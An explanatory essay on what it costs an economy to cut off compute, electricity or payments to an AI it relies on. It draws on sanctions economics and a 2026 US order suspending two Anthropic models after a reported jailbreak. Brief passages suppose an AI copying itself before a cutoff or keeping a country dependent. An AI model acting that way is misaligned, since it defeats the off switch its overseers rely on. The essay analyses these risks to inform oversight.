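# The cost to an economy of cutting off the AI it depends on

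## Why a threat to cut off AI can hurt the one who makes it

An AI system needs chips in data centres, electricity to run them, and money to pay for both. A government or company that controls any of these can threaten to cut off the supply. It might do so to halt a system that is behaving dangerously, to make the company behind the system obey a rule, or to put pressure on the state that hosts the company. But if a whole economy relies on the system by then, cutting it off would also hurt whoever gives the order, and anyone who sees this has reason to doubt that the threat will be carried out.

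### A minister with a switch

In a hypothetical country, banks use a single foreign company's AI model to decide which card payments to block as fraud. Hospitals use the same model to sort scans by urgency and write discharge letters, and software firms use it to produce most of their code. Some of the company's data centres are in the country. The regulator discovers that the model has been reading bank records without permission, and the company refuses to change it. The minister responsible can tell the grid operator to disconnect the data centres and the banks to stop paying the company's invoices. But the company's lawyers also know how many hospitals use the model. They can roughly estimate the first week's losses, and may doubt that a minister would accept them over a dispute about bank records.

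The terms used in research on economic sanctions apply here with little change. A *cutoff* means stopping all or part of the supply of computing power, electricity or payments to an AI system. The *sender* is the government or company that threatens or imposes the cutoff, here the minister's government. The *target* is the party the sender threatens, which may be the AI system itself, the company running it, or a state. *Sender cost* is the loss that the cutoff causes to the sender's own economy or organisation. It excludes the target's losses. It also excludes any harm the cutoff prevents, which the minister has to weigh separately.

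A threat is *credible* when the target expects the sender to carry it out if the target does not comply, so even a sincere sender can make a threat that isn't credible. (If the target is an AI system, "expects" need only mean that the prospect of a cutoff affects what the system does.) A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would badly hurt the sender, because credibility depends on how that harm compares with the harm of backing down. Governments will accept large losses to stop a catastrophe, but only small ones to win a licensing dispute.

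The minister can cut off three supplies. *Compute* is the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the minister can withhold it by blocking chip sales, ending a cloud contract or ordering the machines off. Electricity powers that capacity. Payments are the money customers send to the company and the banking services it uses to pay its suppliers.

Power, buildings and equipment are awkward to withhold from an AI company because the economy that sells them also buys the company's services. An economy that bans ordinary exports loses the revenue from those sales, and one that bans imports loses the goods. An economy that withholds inputs from an AI company also loses the services made with them. The grid operator can survive losing one customer, but the hospital loses the system that sorted its scans. Neither the data centre's electricity bill nor the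 hospital's subscription fee is a good guide to the cost to the economy, because the loss is the work that nobody now does, or that somebody else does later and worse.

A country that cuts off AI services is hurt only if its own people or businesses use them. If the data centres on its soil served only foreign customers, a minister could shut them down with little harm to her own voters, though the customers' governments might protest. A company can also hurt itself this way. If an insurer relies on an AI supplier to handle claims and suspends the contract to force down the price, its claims handling stops the same day.

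### Who needs whom more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman drew on Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe to explain how one country's dependence gives another power over it. He argued that foreign trade strengthens a country in two ways. It brings in useful goods, which he called the supply effect, and it brings influence, because a trading partner that gains from the trade fears losing it. The influence is greater the more the partner gains, and the longer and more painful its search for other buyers and sellers would be. By the late 1930s, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two percent of Germany's. Either government could have broken off the trade, but only Germany's could gain much by threatening to.

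The minister may be in Bulgaria's position. Suppose her country provides one percent of the AI company's revenue. If she stops payments, the company loses that one percent, while every bank and hospital in her country loses a working model. But if a third of the company's data-centre capacity is also in her country, threatening to cut off its electricity gives her much more leverage, because the company cannot quickly rebuild that capacity elsewhere. Which side is more dependent therefore changes with whether she withholds payments or electricity.

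The loss from a cutoff also changes over time. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished *sensitivity*, the immediate loss before anyone has adapted, from *vulnerability*, the loss that remains after users have switched, economized and rebuilt. In their example, two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but the one that can turn to domestic sources at moderate cost is less vulnerable.

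In a made-up example, two hospital systems each lose 10 million euros a week for the first four weeks after a cutoff. One has a *fallback*, meaning another model, an older program or trained staff able to take over the work. It kept a contract with a second supplier and still employs people who sort scans by hand, so from the fifth week its loss drops to 1 million a week. The other let the contract and the staff go, and its loss drops only to 8 million a week. A four-week cutoff costs each system 40 million, but a year-long cutoff costs the prepared one 88 million and the unprepared one 424 million. Their sensitivity is the same, so a target that looks only at the first month will judge them equally weak.

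The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily users can replace one input with another. A value near zero means they can hardly do so at all. For most inputs it is lower in the first week than after a year, and much of the argument over Russian gas in 2022 was about that difference. The difference also matters to the minister because a policy that would look sensible by the sixth month is no use to her if the first three weeks drive her from office.

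### Does dependence disable the off switch?

Several writers on AI fear an extreme version of the minister's predicament, in which an economy comes to rely on AI so heavily that nobody dares to stop it, whatever it does.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought this fear to readers of *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage from a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Readers of the book learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

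Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines better than people at everything. People let the machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Nobody seizes power or deliberately hands it over. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted with some difficulty that he saw merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

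Kaczynski makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that people will lose the ability to run things themselves, which would leave them vulnerable because the staff who might have served as a fallback would no longer know how. The second is that the loss from switching off the AI would be total, which does not follow from the first. If a country's hospital staff had forgotten how to work without AI, the country would suffer badly after a cutoff, perhaps for years. Calling this "suicide" assumes that its people could not survive at any simpler level of technology, and Kaczynski gives no argument for that.

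A quarter of a century later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made a similar argument, in which competition drives the dependence. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose out to firms that accept it. The AI starts with emails and administrative chores and ends up managing supply chains that no person can follow, and by then a firm needs still more AI to keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take back control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which no society can shut off without immense cost, and they expect the cost of switching AI off to grow "more and more prohibitive." Armed forces have the same problem, because a military that gave up AI could not match one that kept it.

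The power grid is a good comparison, perhaps better than Hendrycks and colleagues intended, because operators do switch off parts of it. When supply runs short, they black out one district for a couple of hours and then the next, and hospitals keep diesel generators for these outages. No country could withstand losing its whole grid for a year, but it could withstand many smaller cuts.

The paper's central proposal is that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such sabotage as relatively easy, but they also describe AI as prohibitively costly to switch off. These claims can both be true only if different parties bear the cost. A state that sabotages a rival's project may not use that project's services. The prohibitive cost arises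 when a society stops the AI that its own livelihoods depend on, so a state whose economy buys its AI from the rival would be in the same position as the minister.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers how economies and states depend on people, and what happens if they stop. It notes that labour currently receives about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent, while governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need gives ordinary people leverage even where they have no vote. If AI does the work, and taxes on AI profits fund the state, people lose much of that leverage. This is Hirschman's reasoning applied within a single country, since a strike is a kind of cutoff and strikers lose their power over an employer who has found a substitute.

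Kulveit and colleagues argue that measures to limit the influence of AI often sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. They make no direct claim about an off switch, but the same incentive could arise there. If the minister disconnects the data centres, her own hospitals might try to buy the same model through an office abroad. Kulveit and colleagues add that such measures work poorly when only some countries adopt them. A high cost to the sender can therefore make a cutoff less effective once imposed, as well as making the threat harder to believe beforehand.

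*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this gradual kind for assuming, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. A cutoff is an interruption, so these accounts overlook the period that most interests a sender, when the AI already does valuable work and people can still manage without it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that confidence in an off switch assumes that somebody identifies the danger in time, that it sits in components somebody can reach, and that stopping those components does not create an even greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption. An organisation with legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines may still find it hard to act because it has nothing workable to put in the system's place. They do not think this is inevitable, because independent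 fallbacks, staff who retain their expertise and tested procedures for switching over can all make stopping less disruptive.

They collect the relevant factors in a formula, which in simplified notation reads

C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

where C is the capacity to intervene. L is the ability to locate the dangerous process, O the ability to observe what it does, A the authority to act, and I the ability to isolate or interrupt the components involved. D is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. The formula has no numbers in it, and Sienicki and Sienicki say plainly that they specify neither a calibrated index nor the form of f. It is a checklist in mathematical dress. The checklist is still useful, partly because of a warning that comes with it about redundancy. Spare copies of a system can keep services going during a shutdown, but extra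 copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop. A spare is worth having only if the fault that led to the shutdown does not affect it too.

The claim has become more modest over time. Kaczynski says that switching off would mean death. Hendrycks and colleagues call the cost prohibitive and rising, while Sienicki and Sienicki say it depends on the deployment and on how well people have prepared. None of them measures it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they report no measurements. AI's share of GDP would also be a misleading guide to the cost of a cutoff, because an input can be a small part of a firm's spending and still be essential, as electricity is for most firms.

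General arguments about dependence on AI tend to treat all AI as one thing, but a threat usually concerns a particular supplier. Suppose a minister proposes to cut off one company's model, which her country uses to process scans. If a competitor's model can take over after three weeks' work, the disruption should last about three weeks. It could last much longer if no such competitor exists, or if the competitor rents space in the same data centres she means to disconnect. She would have to find out which is the case to know how much the cutoff would hurt her own country.

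### Four questions for the minister

She first has to decide exactly what she would cut. Disconnecting every data centre, refusing new chips and freezing one class of payments would hurt different people. Then she can estimate what that cut would cost at home, both in the first week and after a year. She needs some idea of the cost to judge whether the company would believe her. The company will be making the same estimate, and a company (or an AI system with aims of its own) may gain by keeping the country dependent.

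She should have asked years earlier what would make the cutoff less damaging. She needs a second supplier under contract, or a ward that still practises working without the model, before the quarrel starts. She cannot arrange either in the week of the ultimatum, and the company will probably know whether she has them.

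## Deciding what to cut: computing power, electricity or payments

A minister who orders an AI cutoff has to specify which system to cut off, whose use of it to stop, how much of the supply to withhold, for how long, and with how much warning. Without these details, a grid operator or bank could not carry out the order. These decisions can affect the cost to the country imposing the cutoff as much as the choice between computing power, electricity and payments.

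### Breadth, duration and notice

An AI company usually sells several models. If the minister bans only the newest, hospitals can go back to the previous one, losing some quality and the time it takes to switch. If she bans all the company's models, hospitals lose the whole service. She might also try to spare some users, for example by banning the model in banks but not in hospitals. Someone would then have to distinguish requests from banks from requests from hospitals. The company can see which account a request comes from, but that account may belong to a software supplier that serves both.

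The minister could instead order the company to run on a third less capacity. If she doesn't specify which requests should go unanswered, the company will decide. It could keep serving the software firms and turn away the hospitals, knowing that the newspapers would blame her.

Each additional week of a cutoff usually costs the country imposing it less, as people find substitutes. The company's losses may grow over time, because customers who have replaced its model have little reason to come back. A minister who gives in after three weeks may therefore have put the country through the most expensive weeks and stopped before the company lost much.

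Notice lets people start switching before the supply stops. In the earlier example, two hospital systems each lost 10 million euros a week for the first four weeks. After that, the system with a fallback lost 1 million a week and the one without lost 8 million. In an eight-week cutoff without notice, they would lose 44 million and 72 million in total. If the minister gave four weeks' notice and both systems could start adjusting that day, they would lose 8 million and 64 million. Notice would save the system with a fallback 36 million but the other only 8 million, because it has little to switch to.

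The company can use the same four weeks to move money abroad, copy the model to another country or ask a court to block the order. A dangerous AI system with internet access might use the time to copy itself. Any harm the model is doing also continues for another month. That may be tolerable in a dispute over bank records, but not if the model is helping someone attack the power grid.

### Computing power

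The narrowest way to withhold computing power is to close one customer's account. The provider cancels the digital key that identifies the customer's software, and requests fail within seconds. A new key restores the service just as fast. Providers do this to customers who break their terms. But if the customer supplies software to two hundred hospitals, closing its account cuts off all of them.

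A provider can also withdraw a single model. The provider's machines keep running and can serve its other models, so customers lose only what the withdrawn model did better. But they all lose it at once unless the provider has a way to tell them apart.

Shutting a whole data centre is cruder. Unless the site serves only one company, it also stops other customers' work, which might include patient records or the tax office's website. The model may also keep running in other data centres. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lists the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as outlets for its model alongside the company's own service.

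Refusing to sell the company new chips does almost no damage at home in the first week, because the installed chips keep working. For the same reason, it cannot stop anything quickly. The damage comes later, when demand outgrows the existing capacity.

The provider can make most of these cuts itself, and the cloud company that rents it machines can make some of them under its contract. Governments need legal authority to make them. In the United States, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement at once and without public consultation. The department has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

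It is doubtful whether the power covers people who only use a model over the internet. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software did not count as an export. A bill before Congress would add remote access to the department's powers, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks this power now. If a sender's legal authority is this uncertain, a judge may end the cutoff before the target gives way.

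### Electricity

A utility can disconnect a site from the grid in minutes. It normally needs a reason such as an unpaid bill, a safety fault or a shortage, so a minister who wanted a site disconnected for another reason would probably need emergency legal powers or a new law.

In 2025, Texas passed a law, Senate Bill 6, that provides for disconnecting large electricity users during shortages. It applies to sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely during controlled blackouts. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can tell large sites to run on their backup generators or reduce their load. The law also provides for paying sites that agree to cut their demand when given at least a day's notice.

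The law gives nobody the power to disconnect a company for misbehaving. A power modelled on it would also have a gap, because a data centre can obey ERCOT's order to take less from the grid by starting its diesel generators, and keep the AI model running without a pause. Some sites also have permanent power plants. Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on its own gas turbines, so a sender trying to stop the machines there would have had to cut off the gas as well.

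Disconnecting a large site suddenly can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to bring the voltage down, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. An orderly shutdown over an hour or two would be safer for the grid and would give other tenants time to save their work, though restarting everything might take much longer than restoring the power.

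### Payments

Stopping payments usually takes longest to work, because the machines run until somebody who hasn't received their money turns them off.

A court or a sanctions authority can freeze the provider's bank accounts. The provider then can't pay its staff or its cloud bills, and eventually every customer loses the service, including those the sender wanted to protect. Lifting the freeze takes a signature, but banks may remain wary of the company for some time, and staff who have left won't all return.

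The minister planned to have her country's banks stop paying the company's invoices. The company could respond by suspending the banks' service, or it could keep serving them on credit, which would cost it little and keep them dependent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. A company with that much money can wait a long time for one country to pay. They also consider the leading AI companies financially fragile, because these companies invest far more than they earn. If they are right, a threat that frightened investors could put more pressure on an AI company than customers refusing to pay.

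An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its owner's behalf, may have its own spending account for buying data or computing time. The owner or the card issuer can freeze the account in minutes, disrupting little besides unfinished purchases. But the agent can still do anything that costs no money and use whatever it has already paid for.

WikiLeaks, the site that publishes leaked documents, lost both computing power and payments in December 2010. Amazon stopped hosting it, but it was soon online again from servers in Europe. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to it. The site stayed up, but in October 2011 WikiLeaks said the payment blockade had destroyed 95 percent of its revenue and that it was suspending publication. A website can move to new servers much more easily than a large AI model can, so losing computing power would harm an AI company more than it harmed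 WikiLeaks. Losing payments would probably take about as long to affect an AI company, or longer if the company had large reserves.

The table compares the options. The times are rough estimates for a sender who wants to restore the supply.

| What the sender cuts | Who could order it | What else it hits | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute:** one customer's account | The provider, or a government with power over it | The customer's own clients | Minutes |
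| **Compute:** one model | The provider, or a government with power over it | Every product built on the model | Hours, once the authorities agree |
| **Compute:** a whole data centre | The site's owner, a court or a government | All other tenants | Hours to days |
| **Compute:** new chips | A trade authority or the chip maker | Almost nobody at first, later anyone waiting for capacity | Months |
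| **Electricity:** a site's grid connection | The utility or grid operator, on legal grounds | All tenants, and the grid if the cut is sudden; on-site generators may keep the AI running | Hours to days |
| **Payments:** the provider's bank accounts | A court or sanctions authority | Staff, suppliers and eventually all customers | Days in law, longer in practice |
| **Payments:** customers' payments | A government, or the customers themselves | The customers who stop paying | Days, if the contract survives |
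| **Payments:** an agent's spending account | The owner or card issuer | Purchases in progress | Minutes |

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made a cut that targeted a single model. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

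The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Formally, according to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have the models. It did not restrict the company's chips, electricity or income.

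The US order to block foreign access to two Anthropic models took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, attributes this difficulty to the shared cloud service, where blocking only some users by nationality was impractical.

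The government had acted on a report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The report came from Amazon, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, and later reported that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could find the same ones. If so, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers, who could use other models, just as customers could get a substitute for the service.

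Anthropic's other models all stayed available, which limited the loss because Fable customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable had also been public for only three days, so a company that switched was roughly back where it had been on the Monday. Businesses whose automated work already ran on the new models had the worst disruption. Woodward and Rogoyski say that some of this work stopped mid-task. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year, with no older version to return to, would have cost far more.

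Legion LegalTech, an American customer that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes its complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". But a company that wants a judge to suspend an order has to argue that the harm is irreparable, and Legion's Canadian developers could still use Opus 4.8. Alistair Carns, a British MP quoted by CXM (2026), wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Even if they had, they are unlikely to have come to depend on it in three days.

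The users of Mythos 5 may have lost more, since they used it for tasks that the public version would refuse. On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic describes the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The order was meant to protect the United States from cyberattacks, but for two weeks it kept a defensive tool from some of the people who defend the country against them. A security researcher quoted in a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, called this an own goal.

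The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to proactively detect and address the models' security risks, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

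Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research, though it said some of this continued existing work. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want the dispute to end.

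Neither explanation involves keeping foreigners out, which was all the order literally required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted on the day that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet that concern. The eventual remedy was a new classifier that screens certain requests from everybody. It has a lasting drawback, because it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce could not have ordered this narrower cut on 12 June, because Anthropic had not yet trained the classifier, but it could perhaps have set a deadline for one.

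In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved customers at first. OpenAI complied under protest. Other customers had to wait for the improved model, but they didn't have to rebuild anything, because nobody outside the company had built on it yet. Restricting a model before release will usually cost an economy much less than recalling it afterward.

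### Signs of a badly drawn cutoff

Before signing an order, a minister should be able to name who will lose service. Few could have done so for Fable. After the models went offline, a legal guide in the National Law Review advised companies to search their own software for connections to them, including indirect ones and settings that automatically adopt the newest model. Companies that needed to search could not have told the Commerce Department beforehand whether they relied on the models.

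The department's procedure also gave other officials little chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). A wider review would have taken time, but a reviewer might have noticed that the order would also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and was still evaluating the models.

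If the order's targets share infrastructure with other customers, it may affect far more people than its wording suggests. The minister can check by asking the engineers who would carry it out which customers would still have service an hour later. For Fable the answer was none. The Commerce Department may have known this and not minded. If Sacks is right, the administration had already asked for the model's withdrawal, and it may have used export law, which deals with foreigners, because that was the quickest power available. In that case the breadth was intended, but the economic cost at home was the same.

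An order also needs to set out how it can be lifted. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government had published no criteria for its action. The company had to find out in negotiations what would end the cutoff. Because the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, it also risked denying model access to some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. They were not exempted until 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5. A better-drafted order would have specified what Anthropic had to fix and who would test the repair, and let its engineers keep working.

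Some of the damage may outlast the order. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway.

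## Estimating what the cutoff would cost at home

Once a minister knows what she would cut, she can estimate what her country would lose. She needs to know how much the country spends on AI services, what fraction of them she would stop, and how easily users could replace them. She chooses the fraction and can roughly measure the spending, but how easily users could replace the services is much harder to find out. For a large cut, it usually matters most.

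### Small cuts

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that makes small cuts easy to estimate. Hulten's theorem concerns the productivity of a single producer, such as a power company. If that productivity falls by one percent, the productivity of the whole economy falls by one percent multiplied by the producer's share, meaning its sales divided by GDP. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy whose markets work efficiently. The same reasoning gives a rule for a small cut in the supply of something:

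loss of output ≈ share of spending × fraction cut

If a country spends 5 percent of its GDP on AI services and loses 2 percent of those services, it loses about 0.1 percent of its output.

The rule works because the price of a service approximates the value of the last unit bought. Suppose a hospital pays 2 euros for each scan that an AI model sorts by urgency. It will keep sending scans until having the next one sorted isn't worth 2 euros, so sorting the least valuable scan it sends is worth about 2 euros. If the hospital lost the service for that scan alone, it would lose about 2 euros of value.

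The rule ignores everything else about the economy, including what users produce with the service and what they could use in its place. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) illustrates how strange this is with Walmart and American electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP. The rule implies that the same percentage cut to either would do the same damage, even though Walmart's customers can go to another shop and hardly any firm can work without electricity.

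### Large cuts

The rule fails when the cut affects more valuable uses. If the hospital pays 2,000 euros a day to have 1,000 scans sorted, the rule counts each scan at 2 euros, which is what sorting the least urgent one is worth. A few scans come from patients with suspected strokes, and sorting those quickly may be worth hundreds of euros each. Staff can sort ten routine scans by hand if the hospital loses one percent of the service, but if it loses half, it has to start going without sorting that is worth far more than 2 euros a scan.

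When an input is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price as it becomes scarce, and its share of spending grows. Baqaee and Farhi correct the simple rule for this, in effect by replacing the share before the cut with the average of the shares before and after. Using the observed rise in crude oil's share during the oil shocks of the 1970s, they estimate a loss of 0.61 percent of world output, compared with 0.23 percent under the simple rule.

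The average is also a useful check on alarming forecasts. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, recommend it after a dispute over what Germany would lose without Russian gas. Suppose a lobbyist warns that losing a fifth of AI services, on which the country spends 1 percent of GDP, would cost 10 percent of output. For that to be true, the average share would have to be about 50 percent, so after the cut the country would be spending nearly everything it has on AI. (The check is weaker if providers respond to a shortage with waiting lists and usage limits, because spending then stays flat however badly users want the service.)

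### A formula for larger cuts

Before a cut, nobody knows how far AI's share of spending would rise. The minister can instead assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else, such as staff time or ordinary software. The standard formula is

remaining output = [s·q^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r), with r = (e − 1)/e

s is AI's share of spending before the cut, and q is the fraction of AI services left, so q = 0.5 if she cuts half. e is the elasticity, and r is just a convenient way to write e in the formula. Output before the cut is set to 1. The formula holds everything except AI constant, including the number of workers and machines.

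Suppose AI's share is 5 percent, the minister cuts half the supply, and e is 0.5. Then r is −1, and q^r is 2. The bracket comes to 0.05 × 2 + 0.95, or 1.05. Raising that to the power of −1 gives 0.952, so the country loses 4.8 percent of its output.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. All the shares in it are assumptions.

| AI's assumed share (s) | Simple rule | e = 2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 | e = 0 |
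|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 18.2% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 30.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 40.3% | 50% |

*Loss of output when half of AI services stop*

In the last column, users can replace nothing. As e approaches zero, the formula reduces to q, so losing half the AI means losing half of all output, however little the country spends on AI. An airline that needs one pilot for every plane is in this position. If half its pilots are ill, half its planes stay on the ground, and it makes no difference that pilots' wages are a small part of its costs. (At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as e approaches 1 the remaining output approaches q^s, which gives a loss of 3.4 percent for a share of 5 percent.)

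Even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss. Moll and colleagues calculate that losing 20 percent of an input with a 1 percent share reduces output by 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution, e, is zero, but by only 2.7 percent if e is 0.05. Anyone who claims that users "cannot" replace AI should therefore say whether they mean not at all or only with great difficulty.

The table also suggests that if AI is hard to replace, the minister's analysts would gain little by spending time on a better measurement of its share. At e = 0.1, raising the share from 1 to 20 percent only a little more than doubles the loss, whereas at e = 2 it multiplies the loss by about nineteen.

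The loss also grows much faster than the size of the cut. With a share of 5 percent and e = 0.1, stopping a tenth of AI services lowers output by 0.8 percent, stopping a quarter lowers it by 5.2 percent, and stopping half lowers it by 30.5 percent. If a government could achieve its aim by cutting a quarter instead of half, it would avoid about five-sixths of the loss.

The formula is unreliable when the cut is close to 100 percent. Whenever e is 1 or less, it predicts that an economy with no AI services would produce nothing, however small AI's share was. That is wrong for now, because economies ran with almost none of these services in 2021. For a near-total cut, the minister should ask what her country could produce with the methods it used before. The loss should be no larger than the gap between that and current output, as long as enough people still know those methods and have the equipment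 for them.

### AI's share today

The leading companies' revenue is still below the smallest share in the table. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Together, the two companies' revenue was about a third of one percent of American GDP, which is roughly $8 trillion a quarter.

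This figure is rough. It compares revenue from customers worldwide with the GDP of one country, which makes the share look too large. It also leaves out every other provider, including Google, which makes the share look too small. Adding the two revenues is slightly misleading too, because the companies count cloud sales differently. iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some of them.

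The share is also changing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they equal about 0.4 percent of American GDP. A minister in another country would need to know what her own residents pay and how recent that figure is.

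### Why revenue understates dependence

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest would still lose something in a cutoff. A small shop that uses the free version to write letters to suppliers adds little or nothing to OpenAI's revenue, but after a cutoff its staff would have to write those letters themselves.

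Falling prices also reduce the share without making anyone less dependent. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers who received a discount still needed the model just as much, and some probably used it more.

Revenue also doesn't measure how critical a use is. A bank might pay the same amount for a model that screens card payments as for one that drafts its newsletter. If both stopped, customers would notice the problem with card payments within minutes but might never notice that the newsletter model was gone.

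### Why counting users overstates it

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent said they had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the results. The share was 17.3 percent in November 2025.

Joining this series to the older one would make growth look faster because the question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it then broadened the question to any business function. In October 2026 it changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and the question now refers to "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The second change seems to have made little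 difference, since 25.0 percent of businesses said yes in the survey that ended on 1 November.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison calculates that an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it across six recent surveys. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of employees who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

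Other counts are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The surveys cover different respondents and define use differently, so a sender could choose a figure to support almost any argument.

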